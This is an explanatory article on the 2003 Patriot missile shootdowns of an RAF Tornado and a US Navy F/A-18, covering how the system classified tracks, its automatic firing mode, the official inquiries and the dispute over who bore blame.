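# Blame for the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18

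## How a Patriot battery decided to fire in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both were cases of friendly fire, which military writers also call fratricide. Blame is still in dispute because Patriot's computer had classed each aircraft as an incoming missile and the crews acted much as the Army had trained them to act. An Army board nevertheless reportedly recommended a reprimand for one officer, while other investigators and critics blamed the identification equipment, the airspace plan, the training, or defects that the Army knew of before the war.

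Patriot is a mobile system of radar, computers and guided missiles for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. The Army fielded it in January 1984, at first as a defence against aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onwards added a limited ability to hit tactical ballistic missiles, meaning short-range ballistic missiles such as those Iraq fired in 2003. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, tells this history from the inside: John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. As Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, had earlier noted, the Army used the system mainly against ballistic missiles from the Gulf War of 1991 onwards. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.)

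### The battery and its battalion

The battery is the unit that fires. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, its main parts are a radar, an engagement control station, a power plant, a set of radio masts and eight launchers. The radar has a flat antenna on a trailer and steers its beam electronically instead of turning, so it covers only one sector of the sky. The same radar searches for objects, tracks them, supplies the data for classifying them, and guides the battery's missiles towards the target.

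Each launcher carries four older PAC-2 missiles or sixteen newer PAC-3 missiles. A PAC-2 explodes close to its target and throws fragments at it, while a PAC-3 has to hit the target and uses its own seeker to home in during the final approach. The crew fires the missiles from the engagement control station, which sends commands to the launcher over a fibre-optic cable or a radio link.

That station is a truck-mounted shelter containing the weapons control computer, the radios and the operators' consoles. It has a crew of three, according to AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer authorises fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to *MOS 14E* (2019), a U.S. Army article about the soldiers who do this work. So the engagement itself rests with "two people inside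 a van", in the words of a description Hawley quotes, and they are often junior.

Several batteries answer to a battalion command post, formally the Information and Coordination Central. This is another truck-mounted shelter, with two consoles and, between them, a panel showing the status of every battery in the battalion. The tactical director, the officer who directs the batteries' engagements, sits at one console, and an assistant sits at the other. The doctrine of the time, set out in the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), did not require the director to order every shot. Controllers practised "management by exception", stepping in to prevent prohibited engagements and leaving the rest to the units below. The manual also told Patriot units to expect tight central control of their fire, to avoid fratricide, whenever friendly air forces dominated the air, as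 coalition aircraft did over Iraq in 2003.

A Patriot battery has a data link to its battalion command post, which has the links to the brigade, neighbouring battalions and the Air Force. A crew that loses contact with its battalion therefore loses most of its picture of the sky beyond its own radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", and that in some cases in Iraq even the connection to the battalion was weak.

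The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes how two headquarters above the battery shared authority. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander, in Kuwait, had operational command of the Army's ground-based air defence units, including Patriot.

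### One track, from detection to launch

When the radar detects an object in its sector, the computer begins to follow it and a symbol appears on the crew's screen. An object that the radar and computer are following is called a track. The crew knows it only through the symbol and the data attached to it.

The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the Patriot radar itself. It does this by comparing the track's flight profile and some other characteristics with criteria that programmers entered in advance. According to the Ministry of Defence, one of those characteristics is the lack of a reply to an IFF challenge.

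IFF stands for identification friend or foe. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The equipment has five modes, which can work together or singly, and two of them are relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a reply much harder for an enemy to imitate.

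A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is a friendly aircraft, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it isn't. A battery gets no reply from a missile or an enemy aircraft, but it also gets none from a friendly aircraft if the aircraft's transponder has failed or the battery lacks the current codes for the mode in use. A single fault in the IFF equipment can count against an aircraft twice, first when the computer uses the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying the track, and again when the crew looks for a reason to hold fire.

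The track now has both a classification and an identity, which the field manual lists as unknown, friendly or hostile. Hawley divides the sequence into four stages (observe, orient, decide, act) and assigns the first to the radar and computer. The crew's judgement enters only at the second stage, starting from the label the computer has already attached. The crew members add what they know from outside the system, such as reports from the battalion, and then apply the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a unit may fire.

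If the decision is to fire, the computer sends a launch command to a chosen launcher. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer steers the missile near the target, and the missile's seeker then locks onto the target for the last part of the flight. An operator can abort the missile until the end of the flight.

All of this can take very little time. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which summarises an account by the Army command in charge of Patriot, gives roughly 90 seconds as the time available to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket. The crew has only the time left over from the machine's part of the sequence.

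### Semi-automatic mode, automatic mode and the state of the launchers

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it. Operators have the same power to abort a missile in flight in both modes.

Hawley regards the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a fundamental change in the operators' job. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gave operators rather more computer support than Hawk, the Army's previous system of this class, but they still made the decisions. In automatic mode they became monitors, a role known as supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated process and intervenes when needed. Hawley judges that Patriot made intervention awkward because the automatic feature was nearly all-or-none, leaving operators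 few points at which they could influence the engagement once it was on.

The difference between automatic and semi-automatic mode can be smaller in practice than on paper. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reserves the phrase "positive human control" for firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving rather than from accepting whatever the system recommends. Semi-automatic mode guarantees that somebody presses a button, but that person may just be accepting the system's recommendation, especially if the crew has been trained to trust the machine.

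A separate setting determines whether a launcher can fire as soon as a command reaches it (ready) or only after the crew switches it back to ready (standby). Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the engagement mode on automatic, apparently because they wanted a second look before any missile was fired. The computer could still pick out tracks to engage, but it could not launch missiles at them until the crew returned the launchers to ready.

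When a battery is in automatic mode and has a qualifying track on the screen, bringing a launcher to ready fires a missile without any further step. An officer who gives that instruction has to remember which mode the batteries are in to know whether it will only prepare the launcher or also fire it. Confusion about this contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

### Where automatic mode came from

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic for automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard needed a person to give the go-ahead at the start, but after that, in Hawley's words, "The computer fought the air battle."

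Hawley thinks that was a reasonable choice for Safeguard. Its task was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where very little else flies, and a government in that situation would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so the chance of mistaking one kind of object for another is considerably greater. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

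Some people in the Army nonetheless wanted automatic to be the preferred mode for Patriot. Studies that Hawley worked on between the late 1970s and 1984 supported the opposite view for aircraft, and when the Army fielded the system, it told units not to use automatic mode. The feature stayed because it was available and because some Cold War situations might have called for it. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too complicated and too fast for operators to run by hand. The Army was pleased with the result and inclined to keep using automatic mode after the war.

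The Safeguard story deserves some caution because it rests on one remark by an unnamed engineer, recalled decades later by Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode early on and whom events seemed to prove right. But the mismatch he describes does not depend on where the code came from. The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion without mentioning Safeguard. It found that Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was largely automatic, a design that suited heavy missile attack but not the conditions of 2003.

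### Patriot's task in Iraq

Patriot's mission in 2003 was defence against tactical ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board states that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. This matches the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, under which a Patriot force set up purely against ballistic missiles would engage aircraft only if higher authority directed it to, and only if doing so did not detract from the main task.

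A battery needed orders from higher command to fire at a track the computer classed as an aircraft, but it could fire on its own authority, in self-defence, at one classed as an anti-radiation missile. The rules that protected friendly aircraft from Patriot therefore applied only as long as the computer recognised them as aircraft.

Coalition air forces flew about 41,000 sorties in the roughly 30 days of the main campaign. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles and that Patriot batteries engaged nine, all ballistic. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1. It estimates that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough that even a very rare failure could be expected to occur.

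Sources differ on how many Patriot batteries were deployed. The Board's summary gives up to 40 American fire units (its term for batteries) and 22 from four coalition nations, or up to 62 in total, but elsewhere it uses the figure 60. The Army's own statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), lists 41 active-duty Army batteries and 13 from the coalition, a total of 54, in eight countries. Nearly all of the difference is in the coalition figure, and neither body explains it. The deployment took more than 80 per cent of the Army's Patriot force, with over 6,500 soldiers, according to a U.S. Army history of the command that deployed the batteries.

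American batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which measures the danger to a pilot on a given flight. But according to Hawley, those batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That gives a fratricide rate of 18 per cent, which measures how often a decision to fire was wrong. This second rate led the Army to ask how its crews had been working.

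### Who investigated

Five inquiries supply most of the evidence about blame:

- The RAF held a board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado alone, in parallel with the American investigations, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in May 2004.
- US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, investigated both shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.
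- An Army board of inquiry examined the two shootdowns and produced classified reports, parts of which Hawley quotes.
- A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance in the war as a whole from August 2003 to June 2004, and issued an unclassified summary in January 2005.
- The Army Research Laboratory, at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, studied the human side of the failures in 2004 under the name Patriot Vigilance, with Hawley among its investigators.

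## How the Tornado and the F/A-18 were shot down

### The Tornado

The RAF aircraft, a Tornado GR4A with the serial number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait with a pilot and a navigator aboard. It had flown over Iraq as the second of a pair, within a larger group of coalition aircraft. The Ministry of Defence puts the impact at 2348 on 22 March 2003, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so later accounts use either date.

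As the Tornado came back into Kuwaiti airspace, the crew ran their checks and found the IFF switches in the right positions. They kept to the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base and had no warning of any fault.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they had no direct link to the battalion command post and little information beyond their own radar. They reached the command post by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to it.

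McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), matches the events in the air with those on the ground. In this reconstruction, the radar picked up the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, but the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile only when the pilot began the descent towards Ali Al Salem. The battery then sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and fired. McCarthy worked from the RAF's published summary, which gives a clock time for the impact but not for any earlier step, so the order of the steps is reasonably certain but the time between them is unknown.

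According to the Ministry of Defence, programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available around the world, which made the criteria so broad that the Tornado's flight profile met them as soon as it began to descend. An anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar it is homing on, and an aircraft losing height as it flies towards a radar follows a roughly similar path.

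The Patriot crew's screen now showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew had at most a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after it began to descend, and killed both airmen instantly, before either had started to eject. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) identifies the men as Kevin Main and David Williams and the missile as a PAC-2.

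Good evidence supports this account. The RAF board had the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. US Central Command's own investigation reached a compatible result. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the investigation's conclusion that the failure of the Tornado's transponder led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft.

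In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) reported, citing unnamed Army sources, that the battery's radar had displayed the Tornado as a cruise missile. Elsewhere in the piece, he reported that both lost jets had appeared as tactical ballistic missiles. The RAF board and Hawley, who read the Army board's documents, both reported that the Tornado had appeared as an anti-radiation missile, and only that label fits the self-defence rule under which the crew fired. This mistake is a reason to treat Riggs's much fuller account of the F/A-18 with some care, since it also comes from unnamed sources.

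### The F-16 and the order to stand by

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's statement that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet and the pilot had fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. A radar "lock" is close tracking of a single aircraft, of the kind that precedes a missile launch, and a receiver in the fighter warns the pilot of it. Shortly before this incident, Patriot's computer had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

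The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar belonged to Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* presents that statement alongside passages from *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign. Lambeth describes pilots responding to a Patriot radar lock by releasing chaff (reflective material that confuses radar), manoeuvring hard and asking airborne radar controllers to have the battery break its lock. One F-16 pilot was glad that the Army had one fewer radar to aim at them.

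It is less clear why the radar locked on to the F-16. The news agency UPI, citing The Washington Post, reported that the battery's crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the system in automatic mode. That would explain a radar lock with nobody at the console, but the report is second-hand and dates from the first weeks of the war. The battery did not launch a missile at the F-16 in any of these accounts.

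Shortly after the Tornado was lost, an RAF group captain announced that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and that British crews were in no danger of an inadvertent engagement, according to UPI. Hawley describes the change that mattered for the F/A-18, in which commanders kept batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. When an officer ordered launchers to ready, whether a missile would also fire now depended on a mode setting in another vehicle, perhaps many miles away.

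Hawley has given two accounts of when this practice began. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he wrote that it became standard in some Patriot units after the shootdowns. In 2017 he placed the decision between the two shootdowns and said the F/A-18 was lost while it was in force. Other evidence favours the 2017 account, because both Central Command and Riggs's sources describe an order on 2 April to raise the launchers' status, which would have been unnecessary if they had already been ready to fire. Hawley attributes the original decision only to "commanders", and it remains unclear who they were or how many batteries it covered.

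### The F/A-18

Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division was driving north near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Its route ran through the Karbala Gap, a narrow stretch where Iraqi forces could have held up the invasion. Riggs had travelled with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the war and attended intelligence briefings on the heavy attacks with chemical warheads expected in the Gap. One of that battalion's batteries was now covering the advance, and its soldiers were on high alert.

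Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over the area, alongside his squadron commander, who was in a second F/A-18. In his last e-mail home, which UPI quoted, White described the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft from colliding and steered them clear of the Army's Patriot batteries.

The official date of the F/A-18 shootdown is 2 April. Aviation Safety Network, a database of aircraft losses, gives the time as 0045 local time on 3 April, based on unofficial sources. Both may be right, since it was still 2 April in Greenwich Mean Time. Riggs puts the shootdown just after midnight on 2 April, which would be a day earlier.

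Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary's account. A Patriot battery misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front line detected the aircraft and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending.

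Each report made the others more believable. Central Command said operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two observers who agree are less likely to be wrong than one if their errors are independent, but the Patriot batteries used the same kind of radar and reported to the same command post. Anything about the equipment or the night's conditions that could mislead one battery could mislead another in the same way.

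Riggs had left the battery before that night, but soldiers later told him what was on the screens. The forward battery had seen many false tracks since arriving in the region, and this one did not resemble them. It had the symbol for a highly credible ballistic missile, with an indication that several batteries were tracking it. The computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position. The command post's display showed the same missile and a second track listed as unknown. The soldiers said friendly aircraft were also clearly visible on the batteries' radars at the time.

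Accounts differ on the order that followed, which is the most important detail in the sequence. The Washington Post's paraphrase is that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary's narrower wording, that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were launched. According to the summary, the command post had to act quickly to intercept the supposed missile, and someone broke procedure in obtaining launch status.

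According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher to reach ready would fire. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Riggs had published much the same account 13 years earlier, in which an officer at the command post told the battery to bring its launchers up, and the change of status automatically launched two missiles.

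The summary's wording is closer to the accounts of Hawley and Riggs than to the Post's paraphrase. They describe an order to prepare that acted as an order to fire, and "launch status" is a natural official term for the same step. But the summary, as NBC News quotes it, does not show what the director intended. Hawley's account is the only public evidence of that. He had read documents from the boards of inquiry, but he does not quote the director on this point.

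Two PAC-3 missiles left the launcher. Firing two missiles at one target is a standard Patriot option, called a salvo, that raises the chance of a kill. White, who was wearing night-vision goggles, saw the missiles, radioed that two had launched, and tried to evade them. UPI reported that he was dead six seconds after the call, and NBC News reported less than ten seconds. Both relied on White's father, who had been told this by the Navy.

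Riggs's sources say that the Patriot crews' screens showed a destroyed ballistic missile and that the crews were euphoric. The second F/A-18's track then changed from unknown to missile on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, but that battery did not fire.

White's aircraft crashed in a lake west of Karbala. Searchers found his parachute intact on the water, so for ten days the Navy believed he might have ejected and be in hiding or a prisoner. Searchers recovered his body on 12 April. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that Central Command believed a Patriot was responsible, after initial reports conflicted about whether Iraqi or friendly fire had brought him down.

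### What the batteries were tracking

The radar was tracking the Tornado, and the computer misclassified it. There are two incompatible descriptions of the F/A-18's track, and a theory from outside the Army about how such a track could arise.

In Central Command's description, a real aircraft was misidentified as a missile in the second shootdown, as in the first. The description is based on a full military investigation with access to the soldiers involved, an advantage no other account has. But only a summary is public, and it does not explain how the mistake happened. The Washington Post pointed out that a ballistic missile flies much faster than a fighter. A radar measures speed directly or calculates it from successive positions, so a jet at cruising speed ought to be hard to confuse with a missile.

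Hawley's 2017 account removes that difficulty. In his version, the missile symbol did not correspond to any aircraft. It was a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The crew fired at it, and the PAC-3 interceptor flew to where a ballistic missile should have been. Its seeker found no missile there and locked on to White's jet, which was nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

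Hawley's 2017 account is weakly sourced because he gives no document or measurement for the interference, and he had earlier written something different. In his 2007 report, he wrote that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", and he used nearly the same phrase in his 2011 article. That wording agrees with Central Command and, read literally, contradicts the false-track explanation. He may have used the official wording in the earlier pieces, while the reports behind them were classified, and written more freely in 2017. He may also have changed his mind. He does not comment on the change.

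Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist known for his criticism of Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War, had meanwhile proposed how such tracks could arise. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, his set of annotated diagrams, starts from how a radar measures distance. The radar sends out a pulse, measures how long the echo takes to return, multiplies that time by the speed of light, and halves the result because the pulse travels out and back. This works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse.

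When two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, pulses from the second radar also bounce off the aircraft, and some reach the first radar slightly later than its own echoes. The first radar may treat such a pulse as its own echo from a more distant object. Postol gives the apparent extra path as *dL* = *c dt* + *dR*, where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the time difference between the pulses and *dR* is the difference in the distances they travel. The false object appears half of *dL* beyond the real one.

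In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the false object appears 15 kilometres behind the aircraft. It also appears higher, because the radar is looking upwards and the false object lies farther along the same line. If the aircraft were 20 kilometres away at a height of 10 kilometres, the false object would appear 35 kilometres away at a height of 17.5 kilometres. Postol argues that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al-Samoud, and the computer would label it as one.

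Postol's title describes the evidence fairly. The geometry is correct, and the effect resembles a known jamming technique in which a transmitter sends a radar delayed copies of the radar's own pulses. To show that it could have happened in Iraq, he estimated the batteries' positions from a slide in an Army briefing and drew the regions where two radars' coverage overlapped. But he had to assume that a Patriot radar would accept another Patriot's pulses as its own, and the diagrams don't test that assumption. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together, alongside other radars. That might explain why the Army missed the problem, if it existed.

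The diagrams deal with the false track, but Postol also gave the magazine a separate argument about the interceptors. He said that after launch, an interceptor should search only a limited area around its target's predicted position. According to him, two of the missiles made large course corrections to reach the jets, and he concluded that something was wrong with the way they locked on. The article does not give his evidence for the corrections. In both his and Hawley's accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew fired at one thing and the missiles hit another. Hawley attributed this to the jet being in the wrong place at the wrong time, whereas Postol saw a second fault in the system.

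Postol suggested that interference contributed to both shootdowns, but it is hardly needed to explain the Tornado's. The RAF board found that the plane's own flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

Interference also does not easily explain why two batteries seemed to detect the same missile, the feature of the F/A-18 incident that most impressed the operators. On Postol's geometry, a false object appears behind the aircraft as seen from a particular radar, so a second radar some distance away would put its own false object somewhere else. Both crews could still have seen what seemed to be one missile if the system merged two false tracks, or if one battery's symbol reached the other over the data link. A single real aircraft in view of both radars is a simpler explanation, and it fits Central Command's version.

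Riggs's reporting has evidence for both sides. In Kuwait before the invasion, he watched Patriot screens show missiles that did not exist. He was also in the battalion's operations centre when a contractor's employee burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. He reported that false tracks were the more common problem. On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, the command post had one missile track and one unknown track, and two F/A-18s were in the air. When the unknown track was later relabelled as a missile too, Riggs's sources took it to be the second F/A-18. The count fits two mislabelled aircraft better than a false track, but it is hardly decisive because other friendly aircraft were in the area.

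Whether the track was White's jet or a false track affects what the crews could have learned from their equipment. If it was the jet, it was moving at an aircraft's speed, and a reply from the jet's transponder would have come from the track's position. If it was false, its displayed speed might have looked right for a missile, and a friendly reply from the jet would have come from somewhere else.

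A recording of the radar data could have settled the matter, but there may not be one. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working on the night of the shootdown, making an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. His team had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders had a long history of breaking down and that spares were scarce.

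## What the official inquiries said about the crews

American and British investigators both cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that someone had broken procedure but that nobody deserved discipline, whereas an Army board reportedly wanted a formal reprimand for the tactical director, the officer who had ordered the launchers put on ready status.

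### The Tornado crew

Central Command announced its conclusions about the Tornado in May 2004. According to American Forces Press Service, the investigators decided that the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The battery was never in danger, but the investigators judged the crew on what it had reason to believe. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

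The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules then in force. Its agreement carries some weight because two British airmen had died and the board had no obvious motive to spare American soldiers. But the check was not fully independent, since the two countries' investigators shared their evidence and the board acknowledged that it could not have built so accurate a picture without the US Army's help.

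The board went further than Central Command on causes. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, five of them to do with Patriot and how the Army used it. The eight include the rules of engagement but not the crew's decision to fire. The board thought those rules were "not robust enough" to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then engaged in self-defence. The computer did the classifying, and the rules could not have changed that, but they could have required a further check before a crew acted on the result. If a crew obeys a bad rule, the fault lies with whoever wrote or approved it, not with the crew. Neither country's published findings name anyone who wrote or approved the rules.

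The board found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It blamed firing doctrine and training rather than the crew, because the Army had taught crews to engage early and trust the system. The board did consider personal error elsewhere, examining whether the Tornado's navigator had switched off the IFF, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not.

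### A broken procedure and no discipline

Central Command posted its summary on the F/A-18 shootdown on its website on 10 December 2004. After describing how the command post ordered the battery to launch status, the summary states, as quoted by NBC News, "However, proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process." It does not specify which procedures were violated or who violated them.

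That evening a Central Command spokeswoman, Marine Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post that there were no plans to punish anyone and that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The breach of procedure may have been minor, or investigators may have excused it because the people involved thought a missile was seconds away. But Central Command had cleared the crew in the Tornado case partly because they followed procedure, and it could not say the same here. Neither news report mentions a finding of no negligence.

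The best public clue to what went wrong at the command post is in a court ruling. White's widow sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, in 2007, and federal judge Richard Stearns ruled on the case in 2008. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) reproduces Raytheon's list of the military's failings in a footnote. Several items cite a letter of 22 August 2003 from the commander of US naval forces under Central Command. According to this list, the tactical director apparently failed to "amplify" the data on the radar screen to determine whether the target was hostile before firing, which violated the Special Instructions, a set of orders from the coalition's air commander.

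Riggs had described what seems to be the same check. Operators could press a tab for "track amplification data", which would show whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. His sources said the missiles left the launchers before anyone could look. If Hawley is right that the director meant only to prepare the launchers, the director would have expected to have time for the check afterwards, which would help explain why it was missed.

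This may not be the breach Central Command had in mind. "Obtaining launch status" sounds more like the steps for changing the launchers' setting, such as who could order the change and what that person had to confirm first. Amplifying the data may have been one of those steps or a separate requirement.

Raytheon also had a strong interest in finding fault with the soldiers. Under Massachusetts law, a later act by someone else can sometimes relieve a manufacturer of liability, and the company offered the acts on its list as examples. It also said the Army had concluded that the operators could have prevented the accident by following proper procedures and doctrine, but that it couldn't prove this without secret documents. The list also includes failures beyond the director's, quoting the same naval commander on an "institutional failure, through training and doctrine" to prepare Patriot for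 airspace shared with the other services.

The report that the Army gave White's family in December 2004 focused instead on false symbols. According to NBC News' *Widow of Navy pilot sues over missile error*, it found that Patriot frequently displayed them and that soldiers had not been properly trained to expect or handle them. White's aircraft had apparently been mixed up with one of these false tracks. Stearns also mentions an Army conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance. These two documents give some official support to Hawley's claim that interference produced a false track. They do not settle whether the symbol on the screen was the jet or something that did not exist, since a mix-up could mean either.

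### The recommended reprimand

The public evidence for the recommended reprimand is a short passage by Hawley. He writes that an Army board of inquiry recommended a "general officer reprimand" for the tactical director "for not terminating the engagement". He says the board found that there was enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement after launch, but he does not say what that evidence was. Hawley had discussed the findings with the senior officer who led the inquiry, so he was in a good position to know about the recommendation. But he was also a critic of the decision, and nobody has published the board's own explanation.

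According to Hawley, the charge concerned only what the director failed to do once the missiles were in the air. It did not cover the order to bring the launchers to ready or any confusion about the operating mode. This may have been a practical choice, because it is hard to reprimand someone for deciding to fire if they did not know they were firing. After launch, the director did have a decision to make.

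The naval commander's letter, as Raytheon used it, may contain a fuller version of the same argument. After launch, the director and others at the command post apparently failed to confirm the target's identity or to notice that it was taking evasive action. They also failed to give a "hold fire" order, which would have made the missiles destroy themselves in flight, although they could have done so right up to the interception. Meanwhile an AWACS, a radar aircraft that helps direct other aircraft, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. If the Army board relied on the same facts, its case was that another part of the coalition's air defences had identified the jet correctly, that the target was behaving like an aircraft, and that the director could have stopped the missiles.

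Hawley calls the board's conclusion "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable than it was once you know the outcome. He thought the reprimand unwarranted. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders' attitudes and a general overconfidence in Patriot's reliability reinforced that training. He did not object to the board's findings as a whole, and told the officer who led the inquiry that research on how people work with automated systems supported its conclusions and suggested remedies.

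The board may have been right that the evidence was there, and calling its finding hindsight bias does not show otherwise. That depends on what the director could see or hear in the seconds after launch. The AWACS track is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Raytheon's list also cites the naval commander's letter for the military's decision not to integrate Patriot with the rest of the air defence system. A correct identification aboard the AWACS may therefore never have reached the command post. White's evasive action is not much better evidence, because it lasted a few seconds at most and would not have shown up in the symbol at all if the symbol was a false track.

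A hold-fire order would have destroyed the interceptors and given up what looked like the last chance to stop a ballistic missile, possibly a chemical one, from hitting one of the battalion's own batteries. But Riggs's sources said the radars also showed friendly aircraft, which was some reason for caution.

On the public evidence, Hawley's argument is stronger than the board's, though the board saw material that outsiders have not. The board's position is also awkward because it criticised Patriot training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking, but apparently faulted an officer for not thinking critically in a matter of seconds. In a briefing in the summer after the invasion, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that after 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, some of the skills that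 tactical control officers needed to keep track of the surrounding airspace "have atrophied". Those officers worked in the batteries, one level below the director, but the briefing shows that the Army already regarded the weakness as a product of its own training.

### What such a reprimand does, and whether anyone issued it

A general officer reprimand, now usually called a general officer memorandum of reprimand (GOMOR), is a written censure from a general to a soldier under that general's command. It is administrative and doesn't require a court-martial. *Administrative Reprimands*, a U.S. Army legal information paper for soldiers, explains that a commander may issue one alone or with non-judicial punishment, which commanders can impose for lesser offences without a trial.

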